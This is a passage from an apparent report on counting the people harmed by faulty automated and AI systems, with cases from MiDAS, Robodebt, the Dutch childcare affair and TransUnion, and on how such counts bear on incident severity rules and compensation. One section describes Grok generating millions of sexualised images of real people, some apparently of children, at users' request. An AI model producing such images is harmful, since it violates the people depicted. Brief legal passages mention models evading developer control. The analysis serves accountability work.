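Published totals for MiDAS range from about 20,000 falsely accused people to more than 40,000. The lower figure matches the first review, which left out a large part of the software's decisions and every decision that involved staff. The higher figure is close to the 44,100 wrongful determinations, but it is also close to 40,195, the number of determinations, right or wrong, that the software made alone. These figures count determinations rather than people, and one claimant can receive more than one. A reversed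 fraud finding also doesn't prove that the claimant was entitled to the money, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. The harm to those people was the accusation and the penalty.

### Linking records

A review of decisions doesn't cover what happened to people afterwards. To find out, an analyst can link the list of affected people to other records, such as hospital admissions, debts or deaths. Linking finds people who never complained, including those who died. Carol Clemens, one of the UnitedHealth plaintiffs, left a nursing facility when her coverage ended and had a brain haemorrhage within a week. Hospital records would show the haemorrhage even if she had never sued, but an analyst would need a comparison group, like the one CBS built for the Dutch families, to tell whether longer care would have prevented it.

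Linking works best when the records show who was affected. If the analyst has to guess, the errors can be large, and courts may reject the result. In March 2026 a judge in the district hearing the nH Predict case refused to certify a class of patients who said another UnitedHealth company had not fully covered HIV prevention care. According to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026), the patients' expert had used claims data to infer why doctors ordered certain tests, and the judge did not consider that rigorous enough to identify the class members. An inference that is right on average can still be useful for a count, even if it is too unreliable to identify individual class members.

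### Capture-recapture

Sometimes an analyst has no full list of cases to sample from, only two incomplete lists of harmed people. Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap. Suppose a benefits model wrongly stops payments. The agency has received complaints from 300 of the people harmed, and a legal aid clinic has 200 on its books, of whom 30 are on both lists. Among the clinic's clients, 15% had complained. If that is also the share who complained among everyone harmed, the 300 complaints are 15% of the total, so the total is 2,000. In general, with n₁ and n₂ people on the lists and m on both,

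N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists together name 470 of an estimated 2,000 harmed people, so about 1,530 are on neither list, and ascertainment is 23.5%. The estimate depends heavily on the small overlap between the lists. A common correction for small samples lowers it to 1,951, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,360 to 2,540.

That interval reflects only chance. The method also assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. This is often false. If the clinic helps its clients write complaints, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 4,000 people harmed, independent lists of these sizes would share about 15 names. If the clinic's help doubled the overlap to 30, the estimate would be halved. If people whose complaints succeed don't need a lawyer, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

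Matching errors also distort the estimate. If six of the 30 shared names are spelled differently on the two lists and the analyst fails to match them, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,500. The lists must also cover the same period and include only people who suffered the kind of harm being counted.

A third list lets the analyst test whether particular pairs of lists are related and correct for it, but it doesn't help with people who have no chance of appearing on any list. Suppose another 2,000 people lost payments but assumed that the model was right. They would never complain or go to a lawyer, so the overlap would be the same and the formula would still give 2,000 when the true number was 4,000. This is a serious weakness for faults that people can't see, and a random audit is much better whenever the organisation still has its records.

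### Counting images and counting people: Grok

A sample gives a good count only of what was sampled, which may be images rather than people. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. In January 2026 it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

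The sampling error for the larger figure is tiny. About 65% of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, or some 30,000 images in the total. The figure for children rests on only about 100 sampled images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from 18,500 to 27,500. Definitions affect the total much more than sampling error does. The New York Times, using a different method and a nine-day period, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women out of 4.4 million.

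Neither figure counts victims. The 3 million includes images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit images. The researchers did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many images showed a real person who had not consented, rather than an invented person or a user who had asked for a picture of herself. One victim could also appear in many images. If 2 million of the images showed real people without their consent, that could mean 1 million people with two images each or 20,000 people with 100 each.

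Counting the different people in the sample would not settle this, because a random sample of images over-represents people who appear in many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 images, of which 500 show one celebrity and the other 500 each show a different private person. Half of any sample will show the celebrity, although she is only one of 501 victims. The analyst can correct for this by giving each sampled image a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of images in the whole collection that show the same person:

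number of people = number of images × average of 1/k in the sample

Here the average is 0.501, which gives the correct answer of 501. But finding k requires searching all 4.6 million images for each person in the sample, which raises its own privacy problems.

### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are even further from a count of people. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from press reports, covers alleged harms and near misses. It groups reports of the same event into one incident, so the MiDAS affair, which involved tens of thousands of wrongful accusations, counts the same as an incident that hurt one person. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure how many people were harmed or how badly.

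The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. It acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of the incidents that occur. The subset is also skewed, because journalists are more likely to cover a strange chatbot conversation than a wrong entry in a credit file, and articles in widely read languages are easier to find. Journalists also can't report a fault that nobody has discovered.

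Even the trend in a database built from press reports is hard to interpret without an estimate of the share of incidents it captures. If growing public interest raises the share of incidents that reach the press from 1% to 2%, the number of entries will double with no change in the number of incidents.

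## How does the estimate change an incident's severity class?

Many laws and company procedures sort incidents into severity classes, which determine how quickly and strongly someone has to respond. Some rules set the class by the number of people hurt, and others by the kind of harm. Suppose a fault seriously injured an estimated 20 to 90 people. That range makes a threshold of 50 hard to apply, but it clearly meets a rule that requires only one serious injury. Such a rule is hard to apply only when the true number could be zero.

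### More than 50 people: California and New York

Two US states have put casualty thresholds into laws on frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first such law in the country. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

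Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both laws define catastrophic risk the same way. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists New York's earlier threshold of 100 or more deaths, which the 2026 amendment replaced, and gives California's as "50+ deaths." The California figure is slightly wrong because the law requires more than 50 people and counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would pass the threshold.

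The threshold applies to foreseeable risk, so a developer can create a catastrophic risk without hurting anyone. A count of 35 injured people does not prove that the risk was below the threshold, since the developer may have been lucky. Actual harm matters for a separate duty to report "critical safety incidents", which in California include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The wording does not make clear whether more than 50 people must actually have been hurt, or whether 35 injuries would be enough if more than 50 had been foreseeable. Other critical safety incidents have no such threshold. They include a single injury caused by a model that the developer has lost control of.

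To be catastrophic under these laws, a risk must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A coding error like Equifax's or Wells Fargo's would fall outside both laws no matter how many people it harmed.

"Materially contribute" is also a looser test than a comparison with a baseline. If a model helps attackers who would have succeeded anyway, the number of excess cases is zero, but the model may still have contributed materially to every death.

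California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death, while New York will allow 72 hours. Few of the methods for counting harmed people produce a reliable number in 72 hours, but New York doesn't require one. According to Morrison Foerster, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

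### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the kind of harm. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death or case of serious harm to someone's health meets this definition. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets deadlines for the report.

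| Incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is one that harms people's collective interests, such as public health, in several member states. The definition depends on how many countries are affected, not how many people, so a fault that harms a few hundred people in three countries could have a shorter deadline than one that harms 100,000 people in one country.

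The number of people does matter under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). It says that providers should report a breach of fundamental rights only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale", and that judgements of seriousness should generally take account of the scale of the harm. It gives no figure for "large". One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The choice of baseline matters here because comparing against the corrected model can leave out the people whose rights are at issue, such as the applicants refused because of their postcodes in the invented lending example.

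Under the draft guidance, a malfunction caused a harm if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the malfunction. This seems to cover harm that the malfunction only made happen sooner, which a count of excess cases can miss. Indirect causes count too, such as a model wrongly rating a patient as low risk and causing a doctor to miss a disease.

The guidance is less clear about harm whose victims nobody can identify. Suppose the Act covered the hospital scheduling model whose fault accounted for about 100 of 300 emergency admissions among asthma patients. The guidance treats a condition that requires hospital admission as serious harm. If the fault helped nobody, each admission had a one-in-three chance of being due to it. A provider that assessed each patient separately and reported only harm that the fault more likely than not caused would report nothing, although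 the fault had put about 100 people in hospital. If the provider considered the patients as a group, it would find it almost certain that the fault had harmed someone. The guidance uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" to explain causation, so it does not settle which approach to take. Considering the group better fits the reporting duty's aim of giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns.

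### When the European rules apply

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but only to high-risk AI systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation did not change the definition of a serious incident or the deadlines for reporting one, but a provider probably does not have to report an incident before the classification rules apply to its system.

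Many models will stay outside the rules even after they start to apply. A high-risk system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance may also change, since the final version had not appeared by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

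Chatbots are more likely to come under a different duty, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. This duty also has gaps. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

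### Recall classes and the OECD's tiers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies recalls of food, drugs, medical devices (including medical software) and other products by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.

| FDA class | Hazard from using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health |
| II | Possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
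| III | Harm to health is unlikely |

For severity class, the number of people harmed matters mainly as a share of the number exposed. Of two faults, the one that harms more people can harm a smaller share of those exposed, as in this invented example.

| Faulty model | Exposed | Seriously injured | Rate | More than 50? | Likely FDA class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing software in one clinic | 500 | 35 | 7% | No | I |
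| Symptom checker | 40 million | 60 | 1.5 per million | Yes | II |

The last column is a guess, because the FDA's definitions contain no percentages. The FDA gives particular attention to the people at greatest risk. If all 60 of the symptom checker's victims came from 1,000 users with a rare condition, those users' risk would be 6%, and Class I would be more appropriate.

The OECD has published a severity scale specifically for AI, which the Commission's draft guidance summarises. An event is a hazard if it could cause harm, an incident if it does, and a serious incident if the harm is, for example, a death or a serious violation of human rights. No tier requires a minimum number of people. In the chatbot example, where 600 users had a crisis, the event would be a hazard if 650 crises were normal for that group and the chatbot had harmed nobody. It would be at least an incident if 400 were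 normal.

### An estimate of 35 and a threshold of 50

Suppose a faulty model sends ambulances to the wrong calls first. By comparing patients with similar ones from before the fault, an analyst estimates that the delays left 35 people with serious injuries they would otherwise have avoided, with a plausible range of 20 to 90. Suppose also that a rule, invented for this example, puts an incident in the top class if it seriously injured more than 50 people. The figure of 50 comes from California, but here it applies to realized harm.

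| How the organisation applies the rule | What it compares | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 35 with 50 | Lower |
| Upper limit | 90 with 50 | Top |
| More likely than not to exceed 50 | A chance of 23% to 57% with 50% | Usually lower |
| "Reasonable likelihood" of exceeding 50 | A chance of 23% to 57% with no fixed figure | Probably top |

The chance of exceeding 50 varies so much because it depends on how likely the analyst considers each value in the range, and three numbers don't specify that.

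| What the analyst means by "35, from 20 to 90" | Chance of more than 50 |
|---|---|
| The truth is equally likely to be above or below 35, with a 95% chance of lying in the range and extreme values less likely (log-normal on each side) | 23% |
| The truth is equally likely to be above or below 35, and all values on the same side of 35 are equally likely | 36% |
| 35 is the single most likely value, and the probability falls steadily to zero at 20 and at 90 | 42% |
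| Every value from 20 to 90 is equally likely | 57% |

We can check the second row by hand. Half of the probability lies between 35 and 90, and 40 of those 55 units are above 50, so the chance of exceeding 50 is 0.5 × 40/55, or 36%. In the third row, the most likely value is 35, but the average is about 48. If an organisation reports only "35", the average could be well under the threshold or nearly at it.

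The phrase "reasonable likelihood" comes from Article 73, where it applies to the causal link, not the number of people. If it were applied to the number, the incident would probably fall in the top class, since even 23% is almost one chance in four. But the Act doesn't set a percentage for "reasonable likelihood".

If the Act's rules on high-risk systems applied to the ambulance model, none of this would affect its class. Even the lower limit of 20 is more than the one person required, so the provider would have at most 15 days to report, or 10 if somebody had died.

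A threshold for the number of people injured also requires an estimate of gross harm, but the comparison with earlier patients estimates net harm. If the faulty model sent ambulances to some patients sooner and spared 20 of them a serious injury, a net figure of 35 would mean it had injured 55 others. A severity class based on the net figure would then be too low, even if the estimate of 35 were exact.

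### One fault, several incidents

California and New York count the people harmed in "a single incident", but their shared definition of catastrophic risk includes no test for what makes an incident single. If the ambulance service has two control rooms and records a separate incident for each, the estimate of 35 becomes 18 and 17. If the uncertainty is also split equally, each range runs from 10 to 45. Neither incident then reaches the top class, even at its upper limit, although the fault and the injuries are the same. An organisation can get the same result by splitting the harm by month, software version or customer.

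Defining an incident by its cause avoids most of this. All the harm that would not have happened without a particular defect then belongs to one incident, wherever and whenever it occurred. Some cases remain debatable, such as whether the two related errors in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool count as one incident or two. A rule that combines errors too readily has the opposite problem, because a large company's unrelated mistakes could together exceed almost any threshold.

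Splitting an incident into smaller ones has less effect when one victim is enough to make it serious. Under the EU AI Act, each part of the ambulance fault would still be a serious incident. Splitting could still affect how the Act's rules on breaches of fundamental rights apply. If a hiring model rejects people because of their ethnicity at 40 small firms, its provider may see a large-scale breach where each firm sees only a handful of rejections.

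### Counting only confirmed cases

An organisation may prefer to classify an incident by its confirmed victims, whose cases it can document. This raises the threshold without changing the number in the rule:

effective threshold = stated threshold / ascertainment

In the earlier example of stopped benefit payments, the complaints and the legal aid clinic's list together identified 23.5% of the people harmed. At that rate, a fault would have to injure about 217 people before the organisation confirmed 51 of them. The organisation would confirm about eight victims of the ambulance fault, and only about 21 even if the fault had injured 90 people.

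The share of harmed people who are identified also varies between faults, so two faults that harm the same number of people can end up in different classes. If an estimate shows that there were excess cases but not which cases they were, as with the asthma patients, the confirmed count may stay at zero indefinitely.

Confirmed cases are difficult to dispute, and a court setting a penalty may reasonably want more than a statistical estimate. They also provide a minimum number of people harmed, if someone has checked that the fault caused each case. Fifty-one confirmed injuries therefore put an incident in the top class whatever the estimate is. Eight are not a good reason to put it in the lower class, because the confirmed count is only a minimum.

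### Provisional classes and false alarms

The most reliable counts often take months. Wells Fargo took about three months to revise its figure, and England took seven to correct its count of missed screening invitations. Waiting for the final number would make the response too late, so an organisation can assign a provisional class quickly. It can then revise the class as evidence arrives, since the first number will often put the incident in the wrong one.

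The EU AI Act already lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. Under the draft guidance, it should also send an initial report if nobody yet knows whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible. The provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later investigation, which helps preserve the evidence an analyst needs to re-score the incident.

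How likely the top class should have to be before an organisation assigns it provisionally depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the incident belongs in the top class, M the cost of wrongly leaving it in the lower one, and F the cost of a false alarm. The top class has the lower expected cost if

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, the cut-off is 25%, and if it is nine times as bad, 10%. The ambulance fault goes in the top class under all four readings of the range with a cut-off of 10%, and under three of them with a cut-off of 25%. To use this rule, the organisation has to state how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, which it doesn't have to do if it only compares 35 with 50.

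Better evidence can lower the class even when it raises the estimate. Suppose the ambulance service has reviewed its records after a month, and the estimate is now 41, with a range of 34 to 48. The estimate has risen by six, but more than 50 injuries now look very unlikely, so the incident moves to the lower class. Without an explanation, outsiders may suspect that the service is hiding something. It would help to publish the range and the reason for the first class, and to set a fixed date for the next review.

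False alarms take up regulators' time. If a regulator received 100 reports like this one in a year, each with a 36% chance of belonging in the top class, it would eventually downgrade about 64 of them, after spending time on all 100 that it could have spent elsewhere. The Commission's draft guidance restricts reporting to serious incidents partly so that authorities do not receive reports that require no action. False alarms also affect the public. Public Health England, for example, wrote to women about missed screening invitations when most of them had never been due one.

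These drawbacks are smaller if the provisional class triggers only steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing the model, preserving its logs and informing the regulator. The regulator can delay fines until the count is firmer. It also helps if reporting an incident is not treated as an admission of wrongdoing, which is the Commission's position on general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

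## How does the estimate decide who is told and compensated?

After classifying an incident, an organisation has to decide whom to tell, whose records or decisions to correct, and whom to pay. These can be very different groups, as they were in a case about false security alerts.

TransUnion, a US credit bureau, sold lenders a product that compared people's names with a Treasury Department list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom US companies may not do business. If a name resembled one on the list, the software marked that person's credit file as a "potential match". Sergio Ramirez, who found out about his alert while buying a car, sued on behalf of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a letter about such an alert. National Review reports that a jury awarded them more than $60 million, or about $7,300 each, and that an appeals court cut the total to around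 $40 million. But TransUnion had sent third parties misleading reports about only 1,853 of them during the period the lawsuit covered.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that only the 1,853 people whose false alerts had been sent to lenders could claim damages in federal court for the inaccurate reports. A plaintiff there must have suffered a concrete harm, which for the majority means one similar to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court limits standing for statutory claims* explains that a false alert sent to a lender passed this test because it resembles defamation, for which a person can recover damages without proving any further loss. The other 6,332 people's alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared these alerts to an insulting letter that its writer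 keeps in a desk drawer, and wrote that "a letter that is not sent does not harm anyone". The 6,332 people had faced a risk of harm, but it had not materialised.

Justice Clarence Thomas and three colleagues dissented. Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* summarises their argument that TransUnion owed its legal duties to each class member and injured each of them by breaching those duties. Thomas also doubted that the risk was speculative, because TransUnion's business was selling credit reports and it had sent out alerts on nearly a quarter of the class within months.

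The majority let people sue only if someone else had received their wrong result, while the dissenters would have let everyone with a wrong result sue. Neither side required a loss, so the 1,853 did not have to show that a lender had refused them. The class in the Equifax settlement fits the majority's rule because it includes only people whose wrong score or attribute went to a third party.

For counting realized harm, where the majority drew the line is better, because an alert that no lender sees can't cause anyone to be refused a loan. The same line would be a poor way to decide whose files to correct, since any of the other 6,332 people might have applied for credit the following week. The majority also accepted that a person facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm can ask a court to prevent it.

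The class also complained that TransUnion had formatted its letters to them incorrectly. The court let only Ramirez claim damages for this because, SCOTUSblog reports, nobody else had shown that they had even opened the letters.

### Three duties, three estimates

The hospital scheduling model wrongly dropped 10,000 asthma patients from the check-up list. This case shows what an organisation needs to know to decide whom to tell and whom to compensate.

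| Duty | What the organisation needs to know | People in the asthma example |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people | Who was exposed | All 10,000 |
| Correcting records or decisions | Whose result was wrong | The same 10,000, who go back on the list |
| Paying for losses | Who had a loss, how large it was, and whether the fault caused it | About 100 of the 300 who had an emergency admission, but nobody knows which |

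Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Sending a letter to somebody who was not harmed wastes postage and perhaps causes some worry, but a patient who doesn't get a letter can miss treatment, and a borrower can lose a claim. The list for letters should therefore be wider than the list for payments. A correction requires names but not proof of a loss, so an estimate of how many results were wrong is not enough. Payment is the hardest of the three duties when the analyst knows how many people the fault harmed but can't identify them.

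### The doubling of risk

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant "more likely than not" caused the loss, meaning a probability above 50%. When the only evidence is a comparison between exposed and unexposed groups, and if the probability of causation equals the attributable fraction, that probability is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. It exceeds 50% only when RR exceeds 2, so some courts have asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. The table applies this rule to 1,000 people who were exposed to a fault and had the bad outcome.

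| Risk ratio | Excess cases | Probability of causation for each person | People who may recover | Harmed but unpaid | Paid but not harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 333 | 33% | None | 333 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 600 | 60% | All 1,000 | 0 | 400 |

The result changes abruptly at a risk ratio of 2. At 1.99, about 497 harmed people receive no compensation. At 2.01, about 502 harmed people receive compensation, along with 498 whom the fault did not harm. Few studies are precise enough to tell these two ratios apart.

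The calculation makes four assumptions. The comparison group must show the true normal risk. The fault must not have prevented the bad outcome in anyone, and it must not have made the outcome happen sooner in people who would have had it anyway. There must also be no other available information that makes the fault more likely to have caused the outcome for some of the 1,000 than for others.

The last assumption often fails. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 cases come from a group whose risk the fault tripled, and 500 from a group it did not affect. Without the fault, the expected numbers of cases would be 167 and 500, so the overall risk ratio is still 1.5. A court that sees only the overall figure compensates nobody. If it sees the figures for both groups, it compensates the 500 people in the first group, who are all 333 people the fault harmed and 167 it did not.

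Greenland and Robins criticised the rule because of its assumption about timing. In their example of soldiers exposed to radiation, the risk ratio is 1.33, which suggests a probability of causation of 25%. But the radiation may have harmed every soldier who developed leukaemia by bringing the disease forward. The attributable fraction is therefore a minimum for the probability of causation. If the comparison is sound and no other evidence separates the cases, a risk ratio above 2 shows that causation is more likely than not, but causation may also be more likely than not when the ratio is below 2.

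In a lawsuit, the rule can reasonably be defended on the grounds that claimants have the burden of proof, and data consistent with a probability of 25% do not prove that it is above 50%. That defense would not justify a company in reporting that a model with a risk ratio of 1.5 had harmed nobody.

### Paying in proportion to the probability

A court or compensation scheme could instead pay each person the probability of causation multiplied by the loss. Suppose each of the 1,000 people lost $30,000.

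| Risk ratio | Total loss the fault caused | Paid under the doubling rule | Paid in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10 million | Nothing | $10,000 each, $10 million in all |
| 2.5 | $18 million | $30 million | $18,000 each, $18 million in all |

The total is now right, but no individual receives the right amount. At a risk ratio of 1.5, the 333 harmed people each get a third of their loss, and the 667 others each get $10,000 for a loss the fault did not cause. Small effects are also a problem, because a risk ratio of 1.02 would entitle each person to about $590, which could be less than the cost of handling the claim. A slight bias in the comparison could also produce that ratio when the fault harmed no one.

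A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer combines the two approaches. It pays in full if the probability of causation is at least 50%, and pays a quarter, half or three quarters of the full sum for probabilities between 20% and 50%. Greenland and Robins's objection still applies to proportional payment because it uses the same uncertain probability. If a fault mainly makes harm happen sooner, a scheme could pay for the average time lost instead.

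### Refunds for everyone: Robodebt

When an organisation has used an unlawful method, it can refund everyone who paid because of it without working out what each person owed. Australia did this after its Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The software took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

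Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and spent the other half on benefits. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000. The system raised a debt unless she could explain the difference, often with payslips several years old.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), which approved the first settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. An administrative tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

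Some of the 433,000 had probably received too much in benefits, but averaging could not show who or how much. The government cancelled all the debts based on averaging and refunded the repayments, mostly between July and November 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds*. Compared with a system that used everyone's true fortnightly income, some refunds went to people who had lost nothing. But the law did not allow the government to claim a debt based on averaged income, so if the law is the baseline, all the refunds went to the right people. The refunds were fairly quick, although a few people are still owed money because the agency lacks their contact or bank details.

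The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. Administrators divided it using a simple interest formula, based on how much money the government had taken and how long it had kept it. Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022) shows that about half of the payments were between A$50 and A$300, and about a quarter were A$50 or less. The formula measured the lost use of money, so someone who suffered months of distress over a debt the government soon refunded got very little.

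### The second Robodebt settlement

A royal commission later published documents that supported the stronger claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class members sought to reopen the case. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement with A$475 million for compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

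| Person | 2021 settlement | 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Had an averaged debt and paid none of it | No money | A$1,000 with proof of a loss, or an individual assessment |
| Had an averaged debt and paid some or all of it | Share of the A$112 million | A$1,750 without proof, or an individual assessment |
| Paid more than a later recalculation showed they owed | Share of the A$112 million | A$1,750 without proof, or an individual assessment |
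| Paid no more than a later recalculation showed they owed | Nothing | A$1,000 with proof of a loss, or an individual assessment |
| Had a debt based on income details they had supplied after a Robodebt letter | Nothing | Nothing |
| Was close to somebody who died, where a Robodebt materially contributed to the death, and developed a psychiatric illness as a result | Not in the class | Individual assessment only |

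More people could claim in 2026 than in 2021, although what the software had done was the same. Any count of exposed people would leave out the last group, because the model had never handled them.

In 2021, about 202,000 of the 648,000 class members got nothing, and people who had supplied their own income details are still excluded. Beach considered this fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them. But some will have spent weeks looking for old payslips and worrying about the result. Whether the scheme harmed them depends on whether a lawful system would have sent them a similar letter.

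The new settlement can also miss people who are entitled to money. The first settlement paid people automatically, but under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), class members had to register by March 6, 2026 to claim. The court later admitted people who registered by May 15. Beach put the registration rate at around 34.4% and called it neither impressively high nor troublingly low. He noted that many class members may struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Even if all of them had averaged debts, they would make up 29% of the 433,000.

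The 125,000 people who did register will get much more than in the first settlement, which came to less than A$300 each, on average, for about 394,000 people. After A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation, about A$440 million remains, or about A$3,500 per person. That average could still change. Caulfield (2026) reported in August, in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, that the funder, which had asked for A$71.25 million, has gone to the appeals court. Any money left at the end goes back to the government.

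People who choose an individual assessment over a fixed payment will probably wait longer for their money. The Department of Social Services expects the first payments before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). Beach's judgment lists projected completion dates of February 2027 for the fixed payments and July 2028 for the individual assessments, 13 years after the scheme began. Someone who chooses the assessment can claim up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness but has to produce evidence. One objector pointed out that people in severe hardship often could not afford medical help at the time, so they may have no records to prove how badly the scheme affected them.

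### Re-scoring every debt

Individual re-scoring can avoid paying people who lost nothing, but only where the records exist. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, ran into missing records with a separate practice called income apportionment, in which it had divided people's earnings across two or more reporting periods. A document on the website Right to Know describes one batch in which apportionment had affected 333 debts. Only 63 of them (19%) had enough evidence on file to be recalculated.

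The agency had recalculated 16 debts by then. Nine fell, by an average of A$352, and seven rose, by an average of A$7,159. Some of the rise occurred only because the original estimates for two debts had covered just part of the period. Even so, an organisation should decide in advance what to do about errors in people's favour. Offsetting them against the overcharges would leave the 16 people owing about A$47,000 more in total, although nine of them had been overcharged. The organisation could instead compensate for gross harm by repaying those nine and leaving the other seven debts unchanged.

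Affected people can wait a long time to be told what they owe. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* reports that the agency paused recovery of the affected debts in October 2023, and that by November 2024 the pause covered 100,360 people. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* says the agency planned to start writing to them in June 2026 and to restart repayments gradually. People did not have to make repayments during the pause, but for more than two and a half years they could not know how much they would have to repay.

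### A flat sum: the Dutch €30,000

In December 2020 the Dutch government decided to pay €30,000 to each parent wronged in the childcare benefits affair. Parents qualified if the tax authority had wrongly stopped their benefit or demanded money back between 2005 and 2019, and if at least €1,500 was at stake. A parent who had lost exactly €1,500 would get 20 times that sum, while one who had lost €1,400 would not qualify. Parents also had to come forward themselves, so wronged parents who didn't would get nothing.

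The flat sum had the large advantage that parents could get it without waiting for a full review of their files. By July 2022 the government had fully reviewed the files of only about three in ten of the parents it had recognised as wronged. According to CBS, more than half of the parents with a final award had received up to €30,000, and the average award was about €43,000. The other awards must have averaged at least €56,000, so €30,000 would have covered little more than half of what those parents were due. A flat sum works better as a first payment than as a final one, provided people with larger losses can still have their files reviewed.

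### When the records are missing

Each of these methods requires a decision about people whose losses nobody can check. In *Consumer remediation* (2022), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) lets the financial firms it regulates fill gaps in their records with assumptions, but only if the assumptions favour the customer. These assumptions should minimise the risk of leaving affected customers out and of paying them too little.

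In one of the guide's invented examples, a bank failed to apply fee waivers and other benefits for ten years and lacked records for some of them. In a sample of the surviving files, 78% of customers had not received a waiver they were due. Where it was unsure, the bank refunded the whole fee with interest. Out of every 1,000 customers like those in the sample, 220 would get money they were not owed.

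A court that required causation to be more likely than not would pay the same people, since 78% is above one half. If the sample had shown 30%, however, the court would pay nobody, leaving 300 of 1,000 people with uncompensated losses. Under ASIC's guide, a firm that failed to keep the records it should have must favour the customer wherever there are reasonable grounds to suspect a loss. A 30% rate would presumably be enough, so all 1,000 would get a refund, including 700 who had lost nothing. This is fair to the extent that the firm is to blame for the missing evidence. Under Robodebt, by contrast, a missing payslip counted against the person who could not find it.

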